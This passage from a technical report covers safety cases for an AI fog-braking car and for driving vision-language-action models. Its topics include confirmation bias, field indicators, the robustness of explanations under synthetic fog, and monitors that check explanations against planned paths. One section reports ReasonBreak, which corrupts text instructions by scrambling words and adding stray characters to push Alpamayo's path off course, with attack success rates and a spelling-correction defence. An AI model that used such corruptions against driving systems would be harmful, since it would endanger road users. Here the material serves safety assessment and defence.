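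The staged fog may not represent real fog. This undercuts claim 2, since all 598 encounters could share the same unrealistic droplets or lighting. To check this, the team could write down the results it expects, then record pedestrians on foggy roads with a visibility meter in the car. Suppose it records 150 encounters and the network detects the pedestrian late in three. A network exactly at the limit would do this badly only about 4% of the time, so the doubt looks justified and the manufacturer should withdraw the claim. If there are no late detections, the true rate of late detections could still be as high as 2%, so the road recordings would support the staged tests but could not replace them.

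The network and the monitor may also share a cause of failure that nobody has noticed. Suppose both receive images from software that increases contrast. In fog with 60 metres of visibility, the added contrast might make the monitor report 150 metres, while camera noise still hides the pedestrian from the network. To find such a cause, the team would have to check the monitor's reading in each encounter in which the network was late. The team could also interfere with everything the two share, including the lens, the exposure control and the processor, and see whether both fail. Giving the monitor its own sensor would remove some shared causes, but the team would have to repeat the tests for claim 3.

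The third doubt is whether the evidence still applies after an update. If the manufacturer retrains the network to reduce needless braking, the 598 encounters will have tested only the old version. Paterson and colleagues note that even without retraining, a network can behave differently if engineers store its internal values with fewer digits to fit a new chip. The team can replay the old recordings to check whether the new version detects each pedestrian at least as early as the old one. If it detects a pedestrian later, the replay cannot show what would have happened, because the recorded car was already braking. The team needs new encounters to settle those cases. The developers must not have used the recordings to tune the new version, and the team must also retest the monitor.

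### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear results in its favour. The loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006 supports her concern. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" had undermined its safety case.

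SMIRK has a milder form of the problem. The published results include its misses for the construction worker, yet the independent testers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Outsiders can question that conclusion only because Borg and colleagues reported the results in such detail.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby respond to this criticism with Assurance 2.0, which makes searching for doubts part of building the case. Developers record these doubts, called defeaters, in the argument, investigate them and keep the answers visible to assessors. The case is ready only when no remaining doubt could plausibly change the decision. Developers must also justify accepting any doubts they cannot remove.

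Assurance 2.0 also calls for assessing how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a good network is late in one encounter in 1,000 and a barely unacceptable one in slightly more than one in 200. Ten successful demonstrations in fog should hardly change an assessor's mind, because the good network would have a 99% chance of producing them and the unacceptable one a 95% chance. A run of 598 successes has a 55% chance with the good network and a 5% chance with the unacceptable one, so it favours the good one by about 11 to 1.

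Leveson's objection still partly applies, because the developers may record only the doubts they know they can answer. A long list of resolved defeaters could make a weak case look thorough. The approach is more convincing if people outside the project write some of the defeaters, have access to the raw results and can delay the release. Deciding in advance what result would defeat a claim also helps, as with the three late detections on foggy roads.

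### When field data defeat the argument

The argument can fail after release even if every test was sound. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are meant to detect this, and each needs a threshold at which the claim or assumption it monitors no longer holds.

For claim 1, the indicator could be how often drivers have to brake for a pedestrian in fog. The manufacturer assumed 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or 20 times in two million hours. If customers' cars record 60 in that time, and the network is late in one encounter in 200, the collision rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, three times the limit. Only 0.3 collisions would be expected in those two million hours, so the manufacturer may well learn from the indicator that the argument fails before anyone is hurt.

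A lack of collisions would be much weaker evidence in the car's favour. Two million hours without a collision would show, at 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is thirty times the limit.

Other indicators could cover the remaining assumptions:

| Part of the argument | Field indicator | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 2: timely detection | Pedestrians who first appear in the object list at under 25 m in fog | Raise the minimum visibility and inspect the recordings |
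| Claim 3: recognising thick fog | Difference between the monitor's reading and nearby weather stations | Restrict the function until engineers have retested the monitor |
| Claim 4: needless braking | Drivers who press the accelerator to override braking in fog | Review the recordings before changing any threshold |
| Claim 5: control of updates | Cars running a combination of software and hardware that nobody tested | Disable the function in those cars |

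The manufacturer should decide on each indicator's threshold, and the response to crossing it, before release, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result. Once an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it monitors loses its support, and so does the top claim. Restricting the function can restore the argument for a narrower operational design domain (ODD), but only with evidence that covers the new limits.

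Some problems do not belong to any existing claim. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The original hazard analysis had missed this hazard and was re-evaluated after deployment revealed it. An indicator can test only an assumption that someone has written down, so engineers working on the fog-braking car would likewise need to read drivers' complaints and crash reports.

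## How degraded images change the text a driving model generates

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces a planned path, rather than the list of objects that the fog-braking car's network produces, and often adds a sentence explaining the path. If fog changes that sentence in a recognisable way, engineers could use the change as a warning.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The two researchers work at NVIDIA and tested the company's Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. For each driving clip, the model predicts the car's position at 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short reason, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead in the same lane."

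The model ran on 1,996 clean clips and again on the same clips under each of eight perturbations, which gave 15,968 pairs of results. The explanations were compared by exact match, so a single different word counted as a change. A looser measure would have missed important differences. For example, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" score above 0.85 on one standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, although only the first mentions the vehicle ahead.

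In the table, σ is the spread of the random noise added to the pixels. The deviation in the last three columns is the difference between the clean and perturbed paths.

| Perturbation | Explanations changed | Deviation over 5 m | Of these, explanation changed | Deviation 5 m or less, but explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 18.1% | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
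| Brighter image | 31.9% | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 35.0% | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| Darker image | 39.0% | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 45.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 52.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

The average deviation was 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same and 21.8 metres when it changed. In light fog, the deviation was 13.5 times as large when the explanation changed. Under the heaviest noise, it was only 2.7 times as large, and even pairs with unchanged explanations deviated by 8.6 metres.

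Priyadershi and Frtunikj used synthetic fog. They equate light fog (scattering coefficient 0.3) with about 500 metres of visibility and heavy fog (0.7) with about 100 metres, the minimum for the restricted fog-braking car. Those distances are rough, because a fivefold difference in visibility should require a fivefold difference in the scattering coefficient, and these coefficients differ by a factor of only 2.3.

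### A changed explanation as an alarm

Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat a changed explanation as an alarm and a deviation of more than 5 metres as unsafe. Across all perturbations, the alarm detected 64.7% of the unsafe cases and went off in 10.2% of the safe ones. In 1,000 clips with heavy fog, it would detect 284 of the 473 unsafe cases, miss 189 and go off in 54 safe ones.

A car on the road could not use this alarm, because the alarm needs the explanation for a clean image of the same scene, and in fog there is no clean image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations from successive images, or training a small classifier to predict large deviations from the text, but they tested neither. Successive explanations also change for good reasons, such as a traffic light turning red, and may not change abruptly if the fog thickens slowly. Speed is another obstacle,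 since the model took 8 to 15 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" with essentially the same confidence on clean and corrupted images, though they support this with examples and do not count expressions of doubt. In one case under heavy noise, "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead" became "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention." The second sentence would be reasonable on an empty road, so a reader without a clean reference cannot tell from the wording that it is wrong.

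### What a deviation of 5 metres means

A deviation of 21.8 metres sounds like a car leaving the road. But the formula in the paper is a norm of the difference between two paths, which most naturally means

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

where each d is the distance between the two paths at one of the 64 points. If all these distances are equal, the deviation is eight times that distance. A deviation of 5 metres then corresponds to about 0.6 metres at each point, and 21.8 metres to about 2.7.

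The paper's other results support this reading. On average, the clean predictions were 2.0 metres from the path the car took, and the perturbed ones were 2.1 metres from it. The two predictions can therefore be at most about 4.1 metres apart per point on average. The average deviation over all pairs is about 10 metres, so it cannot be an average per point.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. On this reading, a 5-metre deviation may not even take the car out of its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side, so it stays inside the lane if it is steadily shifted 0.6 metres sideways. The deviation also reaches 5 metres if the perturbed path follows the same line but is 0.6 km/h faster throughout, which puts the car only 1.1 metres further on at the end. A constant difference of 2.6 km/h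 gives a deviation of 21.8 metres.

The 5-metre threshold is also smaller than the model's normal error, since the clean predictions, measured the same way, are on average at least 16 metres from the real path. A large deviation therefore shows that the prediction changed, but not that it got worse. In the darker images, half of the predictions moved by more than 5 metres, but the average error against the real path rose by only 5 centimetres, which was not statistically significant. Even the heaviest noise raised it only from 2.0 to 2.3 metres. Some individual predictions may still have become dangerous, but showing that would require separate figures for sideways error, gaps to other vehicles and collisions.

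### Would the explanation change without any fog?

Alpamayo R1 generates text partly by random sampling. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random number generator to the same seed before each clean and perturbed run, and conclude that sampling differences do not contribute to the change rate. Resetting the seed ensures that the same image always gives the same text, but a change in the text still may not reflect a meaningful change in what the model detected.

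Suppose the model gives "keep distance" a probability of 51% and "keep lane" 49%, and selects "keep distance" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability. With a random number of 0.50, the clean image produces "keep distance". Slight noise that lowers the probability of "keep distance" to 49% produces "keep lane", although the probabilities have hardly changed. A different seed could have caused the same switch without any noise.

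The fixed seed could also create part of the link between text and path. If the model draws random numbers for the text first and then for the path, a change in the explanation's length changes which numbers the path gets. Pairs with identical text would use the same numbers for the path, but many pairs with changed text would not. Paths would then differ more when the text changed, even if the image did not cause the extra difference.

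The paper does not report how often the explanations change when the same clean clip is run twice with different seeds. The researchers could measure this using the same comparison they used for clean and foggy clips. If 3% of the explanations changed, most of the 16.9% that changed in light fog would be due to the fog, but if 15% changed, most of it could be chance. Chance cannot easily explain the whole effect, because the change rate rises steadily with noise, from 18.1% to 52.7%.

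Two other results suggest that chance affects the measured errors. The paper gives average errors for the same conditions in its main results and again in a comparison of the model with and without explanations. With moderate noise (σ = 30), the average error is 2.07 metres in the main results but 1.97 in the comparison, where it is lower than the clean error of 2.01. The difference between the two tables is larger than the increase under heavy fog in the main results.

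None of the six filters meant to clean up the images before the model reads them had a statistically significant effect overall. The filters reduced the deviation by 9.8 metres in clips where it had been above 30 metres, and increased it by 7.9 metres where it had been below 10. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suspect that smoothing harms mildly degraded images. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because extreme results tend to move towards the average when a measurement that involves chance is repeated.

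### Does the explanation determine the path?

An explanation and a path can change together without the explanation causing the path to change. Fog may alter both by damaging the same image features, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that their result is only a correlation.

They also tested the model without its explanation by limiting its output text to a single token, roughly one word or part of one. The average error rose from 2.06 metres to 2.33 metres. The reasoning may help, or the model may just benefit from the extra computation while it writes. They suggest testing this by having the model write meaningless text of the same length.

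A direct test of whether the explanation influences the steering would change the explanation and leave the image alone. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), if the path depends on the image only through the text, replacing the reasoning for staying in lane with reasoning for a right turn must produce a right turn. If the car still keeps its lane, the image has influenced the path without going through the text. Neither Alpamayo R1 study ran this test, so a monitor that relies on the explanation might be checking text that has no influence on the steering.

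### New wording or a new decision?

The two Alpamayo R1 papers give quite different impressions of how many changed explanations are harmless rewording. In the first, 98.9% of the changes involve a word for an action or an object, and the authors call pure rewording negligible. In the follow-up, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), 71% of the changes keep the same type of action, and the authors call these "surface rewrites".

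Both counts can be correct. Changing "slow down for the lead vehicle" to "slow down for the car ahead" replaces an object word but keeps the meaning, while changing it to "slow down for the pedestrian" keeps the action but gives a different reason for it. Both are real changes under the first count and rewrites under the second, so neither count distinguishes them. That distinction matters if another component uses the text to detect pedestrians.

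About 34% of all pairs had a different explanation, and 29% of those also had a different type of action, so the perturbations changed the type of action stated in roughly one pair in ten.

Among pairs with changed text, the follow-up found almost no correlation (−0.027) between word overlap and the size of the deviation, so partial edits and almost complete rewrites had similar deviations. Priyadershi and Frtunikj infer that the model switches between a few distinct decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with most of the actions staying the same. A shift in the random numbers could also explain the lack of correlation.

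### Noise limits for different scenarios

The follow-up uses the same 15,968 pairs, so it does not independently confirm the first study. It measures how much noise is tolerable in each kind of driving. Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the limit as the highest tested noise level where the average error is less than 15% above the error on clean images. For all clips combined, the limit is σ = 50.

They then sort the deviations of the 5,443 pairs with changed text into six severity bands. The last column below shows how many of each scenario's changed pairs fall into the two highest bands.

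| Scenario | Clips | Clean error | Noise limit (σ) | In the two highest bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |

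The noise limits are uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for stop signals reached σ = 70 in only 56% of the samples, and the limit for intersections did so in 58%. Without the clips that lack a scenario label, the overall average at σ = 70 exceeded its limit by half a centimetre (2.214 metres against 2.209). The figures for nudging right (edging around an obstacle) come from only seven clips and are a pilot result at best.

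The severity bands come from fitting a mixture of bell curves to the deviations. Six curves gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. The last column below, which is not from the paper, converts each deviation into the constant speed difference that would produce it.

| Average deviation | Share of changed pairs | Equivalent speed difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 m | 35% | 0.6 km/h |
| 16.0 m | 31% | 1.9 km/h |
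| 29.4 m | 17% | 3.5 km/h |
| 47.2 m | 11% | 5.7 km/h |
| 76.0 m | 4% | 9.1 km/h |
| 124.2 m | 1% | 15.0 km/h |

A mixture like this can need several bell curves to fit one smooth distribution with a long tail, so the six curves may not correspond to six kinds of failure. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the bands as a description of the data, not of the model's inner workings. They call the top band "emergency", but they have no collision data and present the two highest bands only as a stand-in for real severity.

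### Why stop signals tolerate more noise but fail more severely

Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute the contrast to the kind of decision involved. A traffic light is a bright object that remains recognisable in a noisy image, whereas keeping in lane or judging a gap depends on finer detail. But the decision at a signal is whether to stop or go, so a mistake changes the whole path.

A car approaching a signal at 36 km/h covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds if it continues. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it stops after 25 metres. The two paths end 39 metres apart, and the deviation between them, as calculated above, is about 147 metres, which is in the top band. A car that drifts half a metre sideways in its lane has a deviation of only 4 metres.

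This explains the severity well but the tolerance only partly. The allowance is 15% of the clean error, which comes to 37 centimetres at stop signals but only 26 when following a vehicle. In the first study, the error rose by up to 36 centimetres at stop signals and up to 34 when following. Stop signals therefore pass the test and following fails it, even though the error grew slightly more at stop signals.

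Changes at signals and intersections were also not rare, contrary to what the follow-up suggests. The explanation changed in about 25% of all pairs at stop signals, 26% in lane keeping and 36% at intersections. About 3% of all pairs, changed or unchanged, fell into the two highest bands at both stop signals and intersections, compared with 0.8% in lane keeping.

### Using the results under ISO 21448

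Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose listing each scenario's noise limit and share of severe failures in the ODD. They assign the noise limit to the specification in clause 5.2 of ISO 21448 and the triggering conditions in clause 7.3, and the share of severe failures to the risk evaluation in clause 6.4. Together, the two values form the acceptance criterion in clause 6.5 and support the release decision in clause 12. They call the analysis exploratory because automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLAs.

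Separate entries are useful because a single limit would treat passing and stop signals alike. As an acceptance criterion, though, the pair lacks a way to convert test results into collisions per hour. It does not include how often a car meets each noise level, and others must choose the tolerable share of severe failures. The severity figure also excludes cases where the text did not change, which account for about 35% of the deviations over 5 metres. The car would also have to measure the noise in its own images to know whether it was still inside the limit.

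### Answers without an image

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the text remains confident under heavy noise because, as the image features weaken, the model may rely more on phrases that were common in training. "The lane ahead is clear" is true on most roads, so a model could produce it with little information from the camera.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this possibility with a benchmark called DriveBench. They gave 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images but mostly do not drive, 1,261 questions about driving scenes. Each model saw clean images, images with 15 types of corruption, and completely black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100. These are some of the scores for questions about planning:

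| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| DriveLM | 68.7 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 61.3 | 63.1 | 53.4 |
| Dolphins | 52.9 | 53.8 | 61.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.3 | 44.4 | 27.6 |

Dolphins, a model trained for driving, scored higher with black images than with clean ones. This is partly a grading problem, because a general answer such as "keep a safe distance" sounds sensible in almost any scene. Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. GPT-4o correctly answered 59.0% of those about what other road users were doing with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. Qwen2-VL's score fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, so it clearly used the images. People scored 93.3% on clean images and did much worse on corrupted ones.

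The questions contained clues to their answers because they named the camera and the object's position in the image. From these, a model can guess that a car straight ahead is probably going straight. In the original dataset, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but the object's position is still a clue.

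The models seldom mentioned the corruption unless the question did. When the question mentioned fog, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 9 percentage points. Models given such prompts sometimes replied that they could not tell. Several could also name the type of bad weather when asked directly, and the smaller version of Qwen2-VL was right 76.7% of the time. These models therefore had information about the weather that they left out of their ordinary answers. Asking about fog in a clear image would show whether the word alone makes a model express doubt.

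### Do newer models do better?

GPT-4o and the other models in DriveBench are now old, but more recent tests show similar weaknesses. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no questions about driving scenes and about the same scenes with synthetic fog, rain or snow. The best model answered 78.3% of the bad-weather questions correctly. The models often gave the same answer whatever the weather and made confident decisions from a blank image. SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions where the correct answer was "no" and 44% of those where it was "yes", which suggests that it mostly answered "no".

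A model can be right to give the same answer when an image is degraded, because a red light still means stop in fog. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, 2026) addresses this by pairing strong and weak evidence for the same fact. A model should answer when the evidence is strong and decline when it is weak. The best model without special training was right on 67.3% of the questions with strong evidence, but it answered correctly, declined correctly and identified all the relevant evidence in only 21.6% of the pairs.

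Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to a replication of the Alpamayo R1 studies, reported in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They asked five models, including the later Alpamayo 1.5, questions about scenes with synthetic glare, fog, motion blur or an obstructed lens. On questions from French driving theory tests, Alpamayo 1.5 got 45.5% right with both clean and foggy images. On questions about objects and their positions, its score fell from 50.0% to 47.4% in fog and to 43.6% with an obstructed lens. Another model, Qwen3.5, fell from 42.1% to 29.5% in glare.

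Mammen and colleagues conclude that the models still make some use of degraded images, a less pessimistic view than that of Xie and colleagues. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference, since a model can answer a question about traffic rules without seeing much of the road. In both studies, the models' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In glare, the average gap between Qwen3.5's confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points.

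The evidence linking changed text to large deviations still comes from one version of one model and one set of clips, since Mammen and colleagues did not compare explanations with planned paths. Priyadershi and Frtunikj name Alpamayo R1.5 and Senna, a driving model with a different design, as the next models to test.

### When language-based planners meet bad weather

Good answers matter less than good driving, and Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, measured planned paths instead of answers. They compared planners with and without a language model under six kinds of sensor corruption, and conclude that the language-based ones are more robust. These are the collision rates of the planned paths:

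| Planner | Uses a language model | Clean | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13% | 0.56% |
| VAD | No | 0.22% | 0.30% |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29% | 0.44% |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58% | 0.57% |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only | Yes | 0.18% | 0.29% |
| RoboDriveVLM, with lidar and radar | Yes | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The fog results only weakly support that conclusion. VAD, which has no language model, collides less often in fog than DriveVLM or OpenEMMA, and about as often as RoboDriveVLM with only a camera. OpenEMMA looks perfectly robust because its collision rate was already high in clear conditions. Its path error was also nearly the same under all six corruptions. It receives five seconds of the car's speed and steering history, and may rely mostly on that and little on the image, but Liao and colleagues did not test it without images.

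The tests also covered damage to the text prompts that the planners read. Deleting words from the prompts raised RoboDriveVLM's collision rate from 0.14% to 0.63% with all its sensors working, far more than fog did. With only a camera, the rate rose from 0.18% to 1.10%.

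## Evidence for components that read generated text

Suppose the manufacturer of the fog-braking car replaces the object list with a written description. A vision-language model processes each camera image and writes a sentence or two about the road, and the planner uses this text to decide whether to brake. All the earlier evidence about fog, glare and dirt still applies to this model. The safety case must also show that the text stays accurate enough when the image degrades, and that the planner acts safely when the text is wrong.

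### Three uses of generated text

How much harm a wrong sentence can do depends on what else the component receives.

A planner may receive only a text description of the scene. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an early example, GPT-Driver, in which a language model plans a path from such a description. If the description omits a pedestrian, the planner has no other way to detect her.

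A VLA generates both text and actions from camera images. The images can affect the actions directly as well as through the text, so a wrong sentence may change the car's path completely or not at all.

A monitor may read a VLA's explanation and compare it with the planned path. A safety case that relies on the monitor's alarms needs evidence that they work, even though the monitor does not steer the car.

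### What a text-only component cannot detect

Let W(x) be the text that the writer model, which produces the descriptions, generates from image x. Let R(t) be the planner's action after it receives text t. Image x₁ shows an empty road in clear air, and image x₂ shows a foggy road with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. Suppose the writer model produces "The road ahead is clear" for both. Then

W(x₁) = W(x₂), and therefore R(W(x₁)) = R(W(x₂))

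The planner receives the same input in both cases, so it acts the same way or, if it is randomized, chooses each action with the same probability. A larger or better-trained planner would not help, because the text does not contain the difference between the two scenes.

The proof also covers a planner that stores earlier descriptions, as long as both scenes produce the same series of descriptions. If the series differ, the planner can use the difference to distinguish the scenes. For example, a pedestrian who appears in one description but not the next is a reason to slow down.

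Identical text is common. In the Alpamayo R1 tests, about two-thirds of the perturbed clips produced exactly the same explanation as the clean ones.

Even when the text does change, it may change too rarely to support a useful alarm. Suppose the writer model can produce only one confident sentence and one doubtful one. It writes the doubtful sentence for 25% of the foggy images in which it has missed a pedestrian, and for 1% of clear images of an empty road. A monitor that raises an alarm only for the doubtful sentence catches 25% of the misses. To catch 90%, it must also flag the confident sentence at random, with probability q:

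0.25 + 0.75q = 0.90, so q ≈ 0.87

It would then raise an alarm in about 87% of the clear scenes too.

### One pedestrian missing from the text

In another invented case, the descriptions omit a pedestrian in 4% of fog scenes. A quarter of those descriptions contain some sign of doubt, perhaps a mention of poor visibility, and the planner always slows down in response. If slowing down prevents a collision, the omission is harmless in that 1% of fog scenes. In the other 3%, the car drives on as if the road were empty, and that rate is six times the limit of one in 200.

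More generally, the share of fog scenes with an unsafe response is

o(1 − d) + od(1 − s) + (1 − o)m

Here o is the omission rate, d is the share of omissions where the text expresses doubt, s is how often the planner slows down when the text expresses doubt, and m is how often it ignores a pedestrian the text mentions. The case above has s = 1 and m = 0. If the planner slows down for only 80% of doubtful descriptions and ignores 0.5% of the pedestrians mentioned in the text, the total rises from 3% to about 3.7%.

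Testing the planner's part takes little effort because engineers can write the doubtful descriptions themselves. To show with 95% confidence that the planner slows down for at least 95% of these descriptions, they need to test 59 without a failure. Collecting 59 doubtful omissions from fog recordings would take about 5,900 fog scenes. But the engineers' descriptions must resemble the writer model's, because a planner may respond differently to different wording.

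### Omissions and inventions

To measure the omission rate, engineers can run the writer model on the perturbation test images and compare each description with the labels. They should do this at every measured visibility. They also have to count inventions, which are objects in the text that are not in the scene.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked how well a driving model's explanations fit the scene, but they did not degrade the images. They collected 150 explanations, each with its planned path, from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. An explanation counted as reliable if the images supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasoning made sense. Fifty explanations failed at least one of these criteria. Forty-three of those made a false or unsupported claim about the scene, such as placing a vehicle directly ahead when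 it was in the next lane.

Reliability depended on the decision. An explanation can appear in more than one row:

| Stated decision | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
| Keep lane | 61 of 75 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Change lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yield | 3 of 8 |

Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the figure of one third does not estimate the rate in ordinary driving. One person labelled most of the explanations. The criteria test the claims an explanation makes but do not directly check for omissions, which is an important gap for a safety case in fog. An explanation that omits a pedestrian fails only if its manoeuvre is unsafe or its reasoning is faulty. Engineers would need to count omissions separately, using a list of every relevant object in the scene.

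### Reworded, garbled and missing text

Wording alone can greatly affect driving. Li and colleagues tested LMDrive, a VLA that takes camera images, lidar data and short texts, on 16 simulated routes. They gave it scene information in several formats without retraining it. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Text given to LMDrive | Driving score |
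|---|---|
| Its standard short notices | 32.5 |
| Distances, speeds and signals as separate facts | 38.7 |
| The same facts linked by words such as "but" and "before" | 42.7 |
| Full format of DriveVLM, another driving model | 8.4 |
| Full format of DriveLM, another driving model | 5.6 |

The last four rows use the same scene data, but LMDrive drove far worse with correct facts in an unfamiliar format than with its vague standard notices. The two full formats were also longer, which may have contributed. Shortened versions scored 31.0 and 28.8, close to the score with the standard notices. An update that changes only the writer model's style could therefore invalidate earlier tests of the planner.

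Li and colleagues also added errors to the text. The score did not fall when they left out 20% of road users and added typical distance errors of 5 metres (45.1 with errors, 42.3 without). This is weak evidence about fog because the facts in the text came from the simulator's own data, so the fog on three of the routes never affected them. LMDrive could also detect the omitted road users in its images, whereas in real fog the same pedestrian would tend to be missing from both the camera image and the description.

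Small spelling errors in instructions can also affect driving. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) kept the images fixed and corrupted the text instructions given to two versions of Alpamayo by scrambling words, changing capital letters and adding stray characters, without changing the intended meaning. In 50 simulated drives, the corrupted text pushed the car's position error past a set threshold in 72% of drives with the older version and 48% with the newer one. As in the Alpamayo R1 tests, chance may account for some of this.

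The models largely ignored malicious instructions when the spelling was correct, so it seems that the form of the text can affect them more than its meaning. In tests that tried many corruptions per scene, a simple program that corrects spelling and spacing reduced the success rate of attacks on the older model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. In a few cases the corrupted text led to no explanation, so a monitor that reads explanations needs a defined response to an empty one.

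Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, show what can happen when a component has only text made from poor sensor data. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words and a language model chooses a control script for the car. The language model has no access to the recording. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four language models, with these results among them:

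| Spoken command | Transcript | Language model | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and move to the right lane | Empty | Claude Opus 4.5 | Change to the left lane |
| Wait until the opposite vehicle passes | "you" | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Stop |
| I want to leave easily after the event | A sentence in Welsh | GPT-5.2 | Leave by the exit |
| Stop here please | Correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo | None, it refused |

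The models also received a prompt describing the driving scenario, which may explain why two of the garbled commands still led to sensible actions. When a model guesses well from a garbled command, the garbling is harder to notice. Feakins and colleagues did not deliberately add noise, and they show that these failures can happen without estimating how often they do. All four models have newer successors, but no successor could recover the command from an empty transcript.

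Engineers can also inject errors systematically at the point where one component passes information to the next. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with the object data that a simulated car's perception system sends to its control software. They call the errors hallucinations, although the experiment involves no language model. The car had to cross a street on which five other vehicles had right of way. It did so in 18,356 runs, 9,661 of them with injected errors. The last column, which is not from the study, gives equivalents for a text interface:

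| Injected error | Odds of a collision | Equivalent in a description |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | Higher | It omits the vehicle |
| A vehicle does not exist | Higher | It mentions an invented vehicle |
| Part of the view is missing | Higher | It leaves out one side of the road |
| Directions are wrong | Higher | "On the left" instead of "ahead" |
| Data are about 0.3 or 0.6 s old | Higher | It describes an earlier image |
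| Distances are wrong | No significant change | "50 metres" instead of "30 metres" |

Wrong distances reduced the gap to the nearest vehicle. The researchers either sampled a new error at every step or kept the same error for a whole run. Keeping the same error is more like fog, where a model that writes descriptions of images will probably omit a pedestrian again in the next image if it has omitted her once.

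These tests check the planner alone, and it may pass with text written by the engineers but fail with text from the writer model. The safety case therefore also needs end-to-end tests that run from a foggy scene to the car braking.

### Does the text cause the action?

For a VLA, engineers also need to know whether the text affects the driving. VLADriveBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests this by changing a model's reasoning and checking whether its actions change accordingly, which neither Alpamayo R1 study did. Yu and colleagues report that the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 influences its actions, while that of ORION, another driving VLA, does not.

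Alpamayo's reasoning can influence its path even though *ReasonBreak* found only a weak correlation between changes in the two. A corrupted instruction can affect the path without going through the reasoning. The study also scores how much the reasoning changed, and replacing "slow down for the van" with "slow down for the lorry" need not change the path.

If the text influences the action, a false sentence generated in fog can cause a collision. A manufacturer would have to run the intervention on its own model and include degraded images, because a VLA might rely more on its text when the image contains less information.

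### A monitor that compares the explanation with the path

Yu and colleagues built monitors that check whether Alpamayo 1.5's planned path matches the manoeuvre in its explanation. They tested the monitors only on the 100 reliable explanations, 26 of which did not match the path. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches found, and a perfect score is 1. The ranges cover four AI models acting as the judge.

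| Monitor | F1 | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and rules | 0.38 | 9 | 13 |
| AI judge with the path's coordinates | 0.56–0.62 | 18–22 | 15–28 |
| AI judge that also gets the position in the lane | 0.65–0.82 | 21–23 | 4–22 |

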